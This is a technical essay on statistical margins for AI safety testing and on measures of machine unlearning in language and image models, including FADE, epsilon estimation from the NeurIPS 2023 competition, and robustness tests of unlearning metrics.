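Critics of non-inferiority margins can point to antibiotic trials. In the 1990s, American guidance allowed a margin of 20 percentage points for antibiotics that cured 70% to 79% of patients, while European guidance from 1997 proposed 10. The same data could therefore show that a drug was non-inferior under the American guidance but not under the European guidance.

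EFSPI, a European federation of statisticians in the drug industry, raised the objection in comments on FDA's 2010 draft guidance. It called the choice of how much of an older drug's effect to preserve "subjective" and often poorly understood, and proposed that showing some effect beyond a placebo should be enough. According to Citeline's *Final Guidance On Non-Inferiority Studies Lacks Industry-Sought Changes*, the vagueness of this margin was one of the industry's central concerns, but FDA did not redefine it in the final version. FDA still treats the margin as a matter of clinical judgement.

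The objection is right that no formula can produce the margin. But a rule that passes any model showing no significant difference also has a margin, which depends on the number of prompts. With failure rates near 10%, the observed difference must reach about 8 points to be significant with 100 prompts per model, 4 points with 400 and 2 points with 2,000. Nobody chose those limits based on how much harm they would allow. An explicit margin can at least be criticized before the test begins, and readers who disagree with it can apply their own if the confidence interval is published.

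Lakens and the European Medicines Agency disagree about what to do when nobody can justify a particular margin. Lakens suggests psychologists use the smallest effect they could reliably detect with the sample they can collect. With 100 people in each group, that would be about 0.4 standard deviations. If a small study then needs a very wide margin, readers can see how little it has ruled out. The agency calls it bad practice to choose an "arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial of feasible size cannot exclude a harmful difference. It says researchers should instead admit they cannot demonstrate what they hoped to.

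Both positions make sense for their own purposes. A psychologist who rules out a large effect has learned something, and another researcher can run a bigger study later. But the European rule is better for deciding whether to release a model. If the safety margin depended on a developer's budget, the developer with the least data would get the widest margin, which would bring back the problem the reversed test was meant to solve.

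### What developers disclose

Readers can apply their own margin or calculate a bound only if developers publish the number of failures and the number of trials. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one result that gave both exact numbers for a yes-or-no measure of harm. None of the disclosures gave the correlation between results on related prompts. Kaur also judged that METR's evaluations, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation programme and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy deal more directly with whether good behaviour carries over to new kinds of prompts than with whether the samples are large enough, because the field has no common statistical standards.

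Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. From those counts, Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that cause a failure. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so the published counts don't show how often a user would receive a harmful one.

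## Measuring how far a model is from its reference

An evaluator needs a measure of distance before setting a margin for unlearning. A p-value is unsuitable because the same gap gives a different p-value on a larger forget set. The measures described here estimate a fixed quantity, so extra questions or models make the estimate more precise instead of driving it towards zero. They define distance differently, and some need thousands of times as much compute as others.

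### Three distances between sets of truth ratios

The simplest replacement for forget quality is the gap D, which is expressed as a share of questions. It requires only data that TOFU already collects, but it doesn't measure how far the truth ratios have moved.

The Wasserstein distance measures that movement. It is the area between the two curves,

W = ∫ |F_U(x) − F_R(x)| dx,

in units of the truth ratio. With equal numbers of questions, an evaluator can sort each model's truth ratios and average the differences between values of the same rank.

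For the Jensen–Shannon distance, the evaluator sorts the truth ratios into bins. If P and Q are the two models' shares in each bin and M is the average of P and Q, then

JS = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)).

It runs from 0 for identical shares to 1 for no overlap. Suppose the reference model's truth ratios all lie very close to 0.90, and the unlearned model's differ as follows:

| Unlearned model's truth ratios | D | Jensen–Shannon | Wasserstein |
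|---|---|---|---|
| All fall to 0.85 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Half fall to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Half fall to 0.60 and half rise to 1.20 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.30 |
| One in a hundred rises to 10 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

D and the Jensen–Shannon distance treat a small shift in every answer as a complete mismatch. The Wasserstein distance handles that case better, but a few extreme values can dominate it, and it depends on the scale. *OpenUnlearning* uses a version of the truth ratio that divides the right answer's probability by the sum of the right and wrong answers' probabilities, which keeps it between 0 and 1. On that scale, the Wasserstein distance is 0.014 for the first row and 0.004 for the last, so their order reverses, while D stays the same.

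The Jensen–Shannon distance depends on the choice of bins. With 20 equally full bins, two identical models measured independently would typically be about 0.13 apart with 400 questions and 0.45 apart with 40. Chance inflates all three distances in small samples, so an evaluator shouldn't compare raw values across forget sets of different sizes. All three also ignore which question produced which truth ratio. A model that remembers one author and overcorrects on another could therefore match the reference's distribution by luck. Averaging the absolute difference between the model's and the reference's truth ratios on each question would reveal the mismatch.

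*CLEAR* reports 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance as its forget quality, after finding that the p-value did not change steadily as models saw more of the data. In its main experiments, a LLaVA model that processes images and text scored 0.85 before unlearning, and none of the 11 unlearning methods raised the score. DPO scored 0.84 even though it lowered a combined measure of knowledge about the people to be forgotten from 0.35 to 0.22, close to the reference model's 0.19. A second model, QwenVL2, scored 0.97 before unlearning. Its highest score after unlearning was 0.99, with a method that lowered the knowledge measure only from 0.40 to 0.33, compared with 0.05 for the reference model.

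A model with all its knowledge intact also scores 0.97 out of 1, so a score that high does not show that knowledge was removed. The distance is a legitimate graded score, but readers need the untouched model's score to interpret it, and here the distance was only loosely related to what the models knew.

### Comparing the answers that models generate

Distances between truth ratios depend on a fixed list of right and wrong answers. That can mislead, as with the model that passed off its paraphrased answers as forgotten while reciting the originals. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* proposes a measure called FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence), which uses the models' own answers instead. For each question,

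FADE = E_R[log p_R(x) − log p_U(x)] + E_U[log p_U(x) − log p_R(x)].

Here p_R(x) and p_U(x) are the probabilities that the reference and unlearned models give to an answer x. E_R is an average over answers sampled from the reference model, and E_U is an average over answers sampled from the unlearned model. The first term is large if the unlearned model gives much lower probability than the reference does to the reference's answers, and the second is large if the reference gives much lower probability than the unlearned model does to the unlearned model's answers. The measure is zero for a perfect match and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a difference of 0.7 nats means that one model gives an answer about twice the probability that the other does.

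The researchers sampled 100 answers per question from each model. On TOFU's largest forget set, that makes 80,000 answers, and both models must score every one. This is far more work than computing truth ratios, but it needs only one reference model.

None of the five unlearning methods tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model brought FADE near the distance between two reference models trained with different seeds. Two methods levelled off well above it, and gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further away as unlearning went on. Forget quality gave very different results. Inverted Hinge Loss, for example, looked nearly optimal on the 20-author set by both forget quality and utility, but its model repeated the word "the" when asked what the father of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa did for a living.

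The reference model's most likely answer to that question was that he was a professional videographer. Two other reference models, trained with different seeds, assigned this answer probabilities about 5 and 180 times lower than the first did. The model unlearned with DPO assigned it a probability about 540,000 times lower. Reference models can therefore differ quite a lot in the probability they assign to a made-up fact, and unlearned models can still be far outside that range.

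The same researchers tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by removing the styles of Monet, Picasso and Van Gogh one at a time. They estimated likelihoods from how well each model removes noise from an image, since exact likelihoods take too much computation.

| Model | FADE, Monet | FADE, Picasso | FADE, Van Gogh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reference model, different seed | 0.27 | 1.03 | 1.92 |
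| Before unlearning | 84.4 | 86.0 | 108.2 |
| EDiff | 334.7 | 341.5 | 327.8 |
| ESD | 180.9 | 176.3 | 209.4 |
| SalUn | 214.6 | 213.3 | 216.9 |
| SHS | 171.6 | 186.2 | 149.2 |

All four methods produced models that were further from the reference than the model that had forgotten nothing. Yet a classifier failed to recognise the forbidden style in 98% to 100% of the images from EDiff and ESD. When asked for a Van Gogh, reference models painted in a consistent but wrong style, with browns, blues and wavy backgrounds. EDiff and ESD produced images with hardly any style at all, so an observer could tell that someone had altered the model.

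Whether that is a failure depends on the purpose. An artist who wants a generator to stop imitating their work might be satisfied with EDiff. FADE measures how closely a model matches the reference model, and it penalises refusals, blandness and changes of wording as well as leaks.

FADE can also miss a serious leak. Suppose an unlearned model behaves exactly like the reference, except that it gives the real address of a person it was supposed to forget in one answer out of a hundred, while the reference would give it in one out of a billion. FADE rises by only about 0.16 nats because it averages over answers, yet someone who asked the question 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting the address. FADE also still depends on a fixed set of questions, though not on fixed answers, so it cannot detect knowledge that emerges only under other prompts.

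### Scaling membership inference against the reference

The usual summary of a membership-inference attack, which guesses whether a model saw an example in training, is the AUC: how often it ranks a forgotten example above an unseen one. A reference model may not score exactly 0.5 (chance), because the unseen examples may simply be harder or easier. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* therefore scales the result:

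s = 1 − min(|AUC_U − AUC_R| / AUC_R, 1).

If the reference's AUC is 0.50, an unlearned model with an AUC of 0.60 scores 0.80. Models with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.05 both score 0.10, because an attacker who knows that the second model's ranking is reversed can exploit it as well as the first. The score has no unit and covers only the attack used. Computing it requires one reference model and a set of unseen examples that closely resemble the forget set. *OpenUnlearning* had to generate new fictitious authors with TOFU's original prompts to get such a set.

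Their privacy score is the harmonic mean of four such scaled results. The reference model scores 1.00 and the model before unlearning scores 0.10. SimNPO scored highest of the eight methods they compared, at 0.63. Four methods scored below 0.10, including gradient difference at 0.003. By this measure, these methods left the model easier to tell from the reference than it was before unlearning.

Their overall ranking shows how much the comparison with a reference matters. It combines privacy, utility and a memorisation score that is higher when the model recalls less. Gradient difference came last with 0.009, but it came first with 0.87 when the privacy score was left out. The reference model, which recalls a fair amount by guessing plausible sentences, would get only about 0.47 on utility and memorisation. Without the privacy score, the ranking doesn't measure unlearning, because it puts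 a damaged model ahead of the model it is supposed to imitate.

Scaled scores also need confidence intervals. An AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.02 with 400 forgotten and 400 unseen examples, and about 0.065 with 40 of each. Dividing by 0.5 doubles these errors, so a scaled score on a 2-author forget set (40 examples) could be off by 0.25 through chance alone.

### Turning a test's error rates into a distance

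A hypothesis test can produce a legitimate graded score if the score comes from the test's error rates rather than its p-value. Researchers estimate the privacy parameter ε this way. Ribero and colleagues fixed ε in advance as a tolerance, which means that no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely from unlearned models as from retrained ones, or the reverse, apart from a small allowance δ.

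Suppose an attacker looks at a model's output and guesses whether someone unlearned or retrained it. The attacker says "unlearned" for 70% of unlearned models and 10% of retrained ones. That verdict is an outcome, and it is 7 times as likely for unlearned models, so ε must be at least ln 7 ≈ 1.95 if δ is zero. The verdict "retrained" gives a weaker limit, since 90% against 30% is a ratio of 3. In general, if the attacker wrongly labels a share a of the retrained models and a share b of the unlearned ones, the estimate is

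ε̂ = max{ln((1 − δ − a)/b), ln((1 − δ − b)/a)}.

Testing more models would estimate a and b more precisely, but it wouldn't systematically raise or lower ε̂. The 95% interval for this attacker's ε runs from about 1.7 to 2.2 with 500 models of each kind, and from 1.1 to 2.8 with 50 of each. The estimate is a lower limit on the true ε, because a better attacker might achieve a higher value.

The best-known use of this approach was the 2023 competition at NeurIPS. Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, describe how it worked. Contestants received no data. They had to write an algorithm that would make an image classifier, trained to estimate people's ages from their faces, forget about 2% of its training images after some of the people asked for deletion. The organisers scored 1,923 submissions from 1,121 teams as follows:

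1. Run the algorithm 512 times to get 512 unlearned models, and train 512 models from scratch without the forgotten images.
2. For each forgotten image, record every model's confidence in the correct age group. This gives one set of 512 numbers for unlearned models and another for retrained ones.
3. Try many rules for telling the two sets apart, using either one threshold or two. Calculate ε̂ for each rule and keep the largest.
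4. Give each image points according to its ε̂, halving the points for every additional 0.5, and average over all the images.
5. Reduce the result if the unlearned models are less accurate than the retrained ones.

Rules with two thresholds matter because some algorithms produced unlearned models whose confidence was too uniform. These models' values fell in the middle of the retrained models' range, where a single threshold can't separate the unlearned models from the retrained ones.

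Estimating ε for each image is the most valuable part of the design, since each deletion request comes from a particular person. Triantafillou and colleagues found that ε̂ varied widely within the same algorithm. Some images were hard for all 12 algorithms they analysed, but the two that forgot best often disagreed about which images were hardest. The final average hides much of this variation. Because the points halve so quickly as ε̂ rises, images with an ε̂ of 3 and 6 both contribute almost nothing, although the person in the second is about 20 times more exposed. The organisers considered reporting the worst image instead, but decided that this would be too pessimistic and would barely separate the algorithms. That choice is sensible for a leaderboard, but not for the person in the worst image.

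The largest finite ε̂ is also limited to about ln 512 ≈ 6.2, because with 512 models the smallest error rate above zero is 1 in 512. The organisers assigned an infinite ε̂ when a rule made no errors, and they discarded any rule for which only one of the two error rates was zero. They also chose the best rule on the same models they used to measure its errors, which exaggerates ε̂. When they measured the errors on fresh models, the algorithms' forgetting scores rose slightly and the ranking didn't change.

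### The cost of estimating ε

The competition's 512 unlearned models started from a single original model to save computing. The most thorough design in the later analysis used 1,024 new models of each kind for each of 20 estimates, which takes 20,480 original models and as many retrained ones. Drawing repeatedly from a pool of 8,192 gave similar results with less than half the compute, as did training 1,024 of each once and reusing them. Only the competition's design gave noticeably different results, because it gave one of the leading algorithms too low a score. That algorithm adds no random noise, so its unlearned models probably stayed too close to the single original.

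This could be feasible for small language models. Lanyon and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on TOFU in ten minutes, and at that rate one machine would need about a week to produce 512 retrained and 512 original models. For a large commercial model, training even two would be infeasible.

Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge the objection that an evaluation requiring far more computation than retraining defeats the purpose of approximate unlearning. A developer could evaluate an algorithm thoroughly once and then reuse it, but only if its performance carries over to new data. They tested whether it does on images of handwritten characters. Some leading algorithms still worked well with little or no adjustment, but for another they found no good settings in the range they tried. This means one thorough evaluation isn't enough to justify trusting an algorithm on every later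 request.

Many papers on image classifiers report the gap between the unlearned model's accuracy on the forget set and the retrained model's. This gap takes less compute to measure than ε, but it is a poor substitute because algorithms with similar accuracy gaps had very different forgetting scores.

A small estimated ε also does not cover outputs that the evaluator never examined. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, altered forgotten images too slightly for a person to notice. For more than 7% of the forgotten images in CIFAR-10, the unlearned classifier still recognised altered versions that a retrained one did not. They also prove that such disagreements are inevitable for inputs with many dimensions, but the proof assumes that the two models already disagree on at least half of all possible inputs. The experiment is the stronger evidence, and it suggests including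 altered versions of the forgotten examples when estimating ε.

### Putting an interval around D

Most developers will have one reference model and a few hundred questions, so D is probably the measure they can most easily report. They can attach an interval to it with the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far a measured cumulative curve can stray from the true one. For n independent questions,

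P(largest error in the curve > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²).

There are two curves, so the evaluator allows each a 2.5% chance of an error larger than t. Setting the right-hand side to 0.025 gives t = √(ln 80 / 2n). With at least 95% confidence, both curves are within t of the truth, so the true gap is within 2t of the observed gap.

| Questions | 2t | True gaps compatible with an observed D of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
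| 40 | 0.47 | 0 to 0.62 |
| 200 | 0.21 | 0 to 0.36 |
| 400 | 0.15 | 0.002 to 0.30 |

With 40 questions, an observed gap of 0.15 gives a forget quality of 0.77. The true gap could still be larger than 0.45, the gap that Maini and colleagues' results imply for a model that had forgotten nothing, and readers cannot tell this from the forget quality.

The interval remains valid when both models answer the same questions, because if two events each have at most a 2.5% chance, the chance that at least one happens is at most 5%, however strongly they are correlated. But the interval is wider than it needs to be. With 400 questions, its lower end is close to zero, although the KS test gives a p-value of 0.0002 for the same data. An evaluator who observes a gap of 0.05 and wants to show that the true gap is below a margin of 0.15 would need about 880 questions with this method, and about 3,500 for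 a margin of 0.10.

The inequality assumes that the questions within each model's sample are independent, but TOFU has 20 questions about each author. If the correlation within authors is 0.1, 400 questions give only as much information as about 138 independent ones, and the upper end of the interval rises from 0.30 to roughly 0.40.

Resampling by author handles both the grouping and the pairing:

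1. Calculate the difference between the two models' cumulative curves at every value of the truth ratio.
2. Draw 20 authors at random from the 20 in the forget set, allowing repeats, and keep all of each author's questions with both models' truth ratios.
3. Recalculate the difference curve and record how far it is from the original difference curve at the point where they are furthest apart.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the value c that 95% of the recorded distances do not exceed.

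The interval runs from D − c, or zero if that is negative, to D + c. Skipping the third step and taking the spread of the resampled values of D works badly when the models match well, because D cannot be negative and each round of resampling adds chance gaps of its own. The full procedure is only approximate with 20 authors, and it is useless with 2 because there are only three different combinations to draw.

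### Using a second reference model as the zero point

None of these intervals allows for the randomness of training. A second reference model, trained on the same data with a different seed, shows how much distance that randomness creates. If d is the unlearned model's distance from the reference, d₀ the second reference model's distance, and d₁ the distance of the model before unlearning, then

remaining distance = (d − d₀) / (d₁ − d₀).

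A result of 0 means that the unlearned model is as close to the reference as another retrained model would be, and 1 means that unlearning made no progress. For the image generators that *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* tested, the remaining distance ranges from about 1.4 for SHS on Van Gogh to 4.0 for EDiff on Monet. These values are much easier to interpret than a FADE of 149.2 or 334.7.

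Two reference models give only one estimate of d₀, but three seeds give three pairs to average. The extra models matter most for FADE, which takes the absolute value of each term because sampling noise can make an estimate negative. When two models match, noise can then only increase the total. The second reference model's distance contains the same kind of noise, so subtracting it removes much of this inflation.

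If retrained models vary a great deal, d₀ is large, and calibration can miss a real leak in an unlearned model because the leak falls within that variation. More seeds won't fix this, so the evaluator should publish d, d₀ and d₁ separately to let readers see whether a low remaining distance reflects a good match or a noisy reference.

### Testing the measures themselves

A measure of unlearning should at least detect whether a model was trained on the forget set. *OpenUnlearning* checks this with 60 small Llama models whose training data are known. Thirty were trained on facts about the 20 forgotten authors, in one of three forms: the original questions, paraphrased answers or biographies. The other 30 were trained on no true facts about those authors, though some were trained on wrong answers about them or on biographies of celebrities. The models also vary in learning rate and length of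 training. A measure's faithfulness is how often it ranks a model from the first group above one from the second.

The developers then tested robustness on unlearned models in two ways. In one test, they compressed the models to 4-bit precision, which shouldn't restore any knowledge. In the other, they trained each model for one more pass over the forget set and compared its improvement with a reference model's. If the reference's score rises by 0.2 and the unlearned model's by 0.5, the measure gets 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, a lower score because the unlearned model recovered faster.

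| Measure | Faithfulness | Compression | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership inference (LOSS attack) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |

Extraction strength is the share of an answer that a model can complete correctly when given the beginning. A model that needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer to get the rest right scores 0.75.

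With 30 models in each group, a faithfulness value of 0.92 has a margin of error of about 0.07. Small differences could therefore be due to chance, and the test doesn't show that the truth ratio is more faithful than extraction strength. The differences in robustness are larger.

The software includes forget quality, but it isn't one of the 12 measures compared. The truth ratio's high faithfulness doesn't show that forget quality is faithful, because forget quality adds a reference model, a KS test and a conversion to a p-value, and any of these could make it less faithful. The comparison also leaves out D, the other distances and FADE.

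In May 2026, *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* extended the comparison to 20 measures, again without forget quality. It also corrected a flaw in the robustness formulas, which penalised a measure only when its reading rose. Compression can make a model write worse, which lowers its ROUGE score whatever it knows, and the old formula treated that as perfectly stable. The new one penalises changes in both directions. If m and m′ are the readings before and after compression, the measure gets

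1 − |m′ − m| / (|m′| + |m|).

With the new formulas, the truth ratio scored 0.54 overall, compared with 0.73 in the earlier study, while extraction strength remained near the top at 0.88. Scaling membership inference against a reference model helped only slightly. The four scaled versions scored 0.69 to 0.79 overall, and the raw ones scored 0.68 to 0.77. The scaled versions were more robust to relearning but less stable under compression.

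The paper's own measure, the Unlearning Depth Score, scored highest, at 0.95. It copies internal activations from the unlearned model into the model from before unlearning and measures how much less likely the right answers become. It then divides that drop by the drop that the reference model's activations cause. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in the reference. The score cannot exceed 1, so a model that unlearning has badly damaged could also score 1, and a separate check for damage is needed. The measure also requires access to the weights of all three models.

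The researchers also ran a test that suits graded scores better than faithfulness does. Faithfulness only requires a measure to separate two groups, and a measure could do that perfectly even if its intermediate values meant nothing. They scored models that had never seen 10%, 50% or 100% of the forget set. The 1-billion-parameter models scored 0.15, 0.50 and 1.00, close to the true proportions, and the 8-billion-parameter models scored 0.10, 0.46 and 1.00. With very little effort, an evaluator could compute D, the Wasserstein distance and forget quality on the same models and see whether half the knowledge produces about half the distance.
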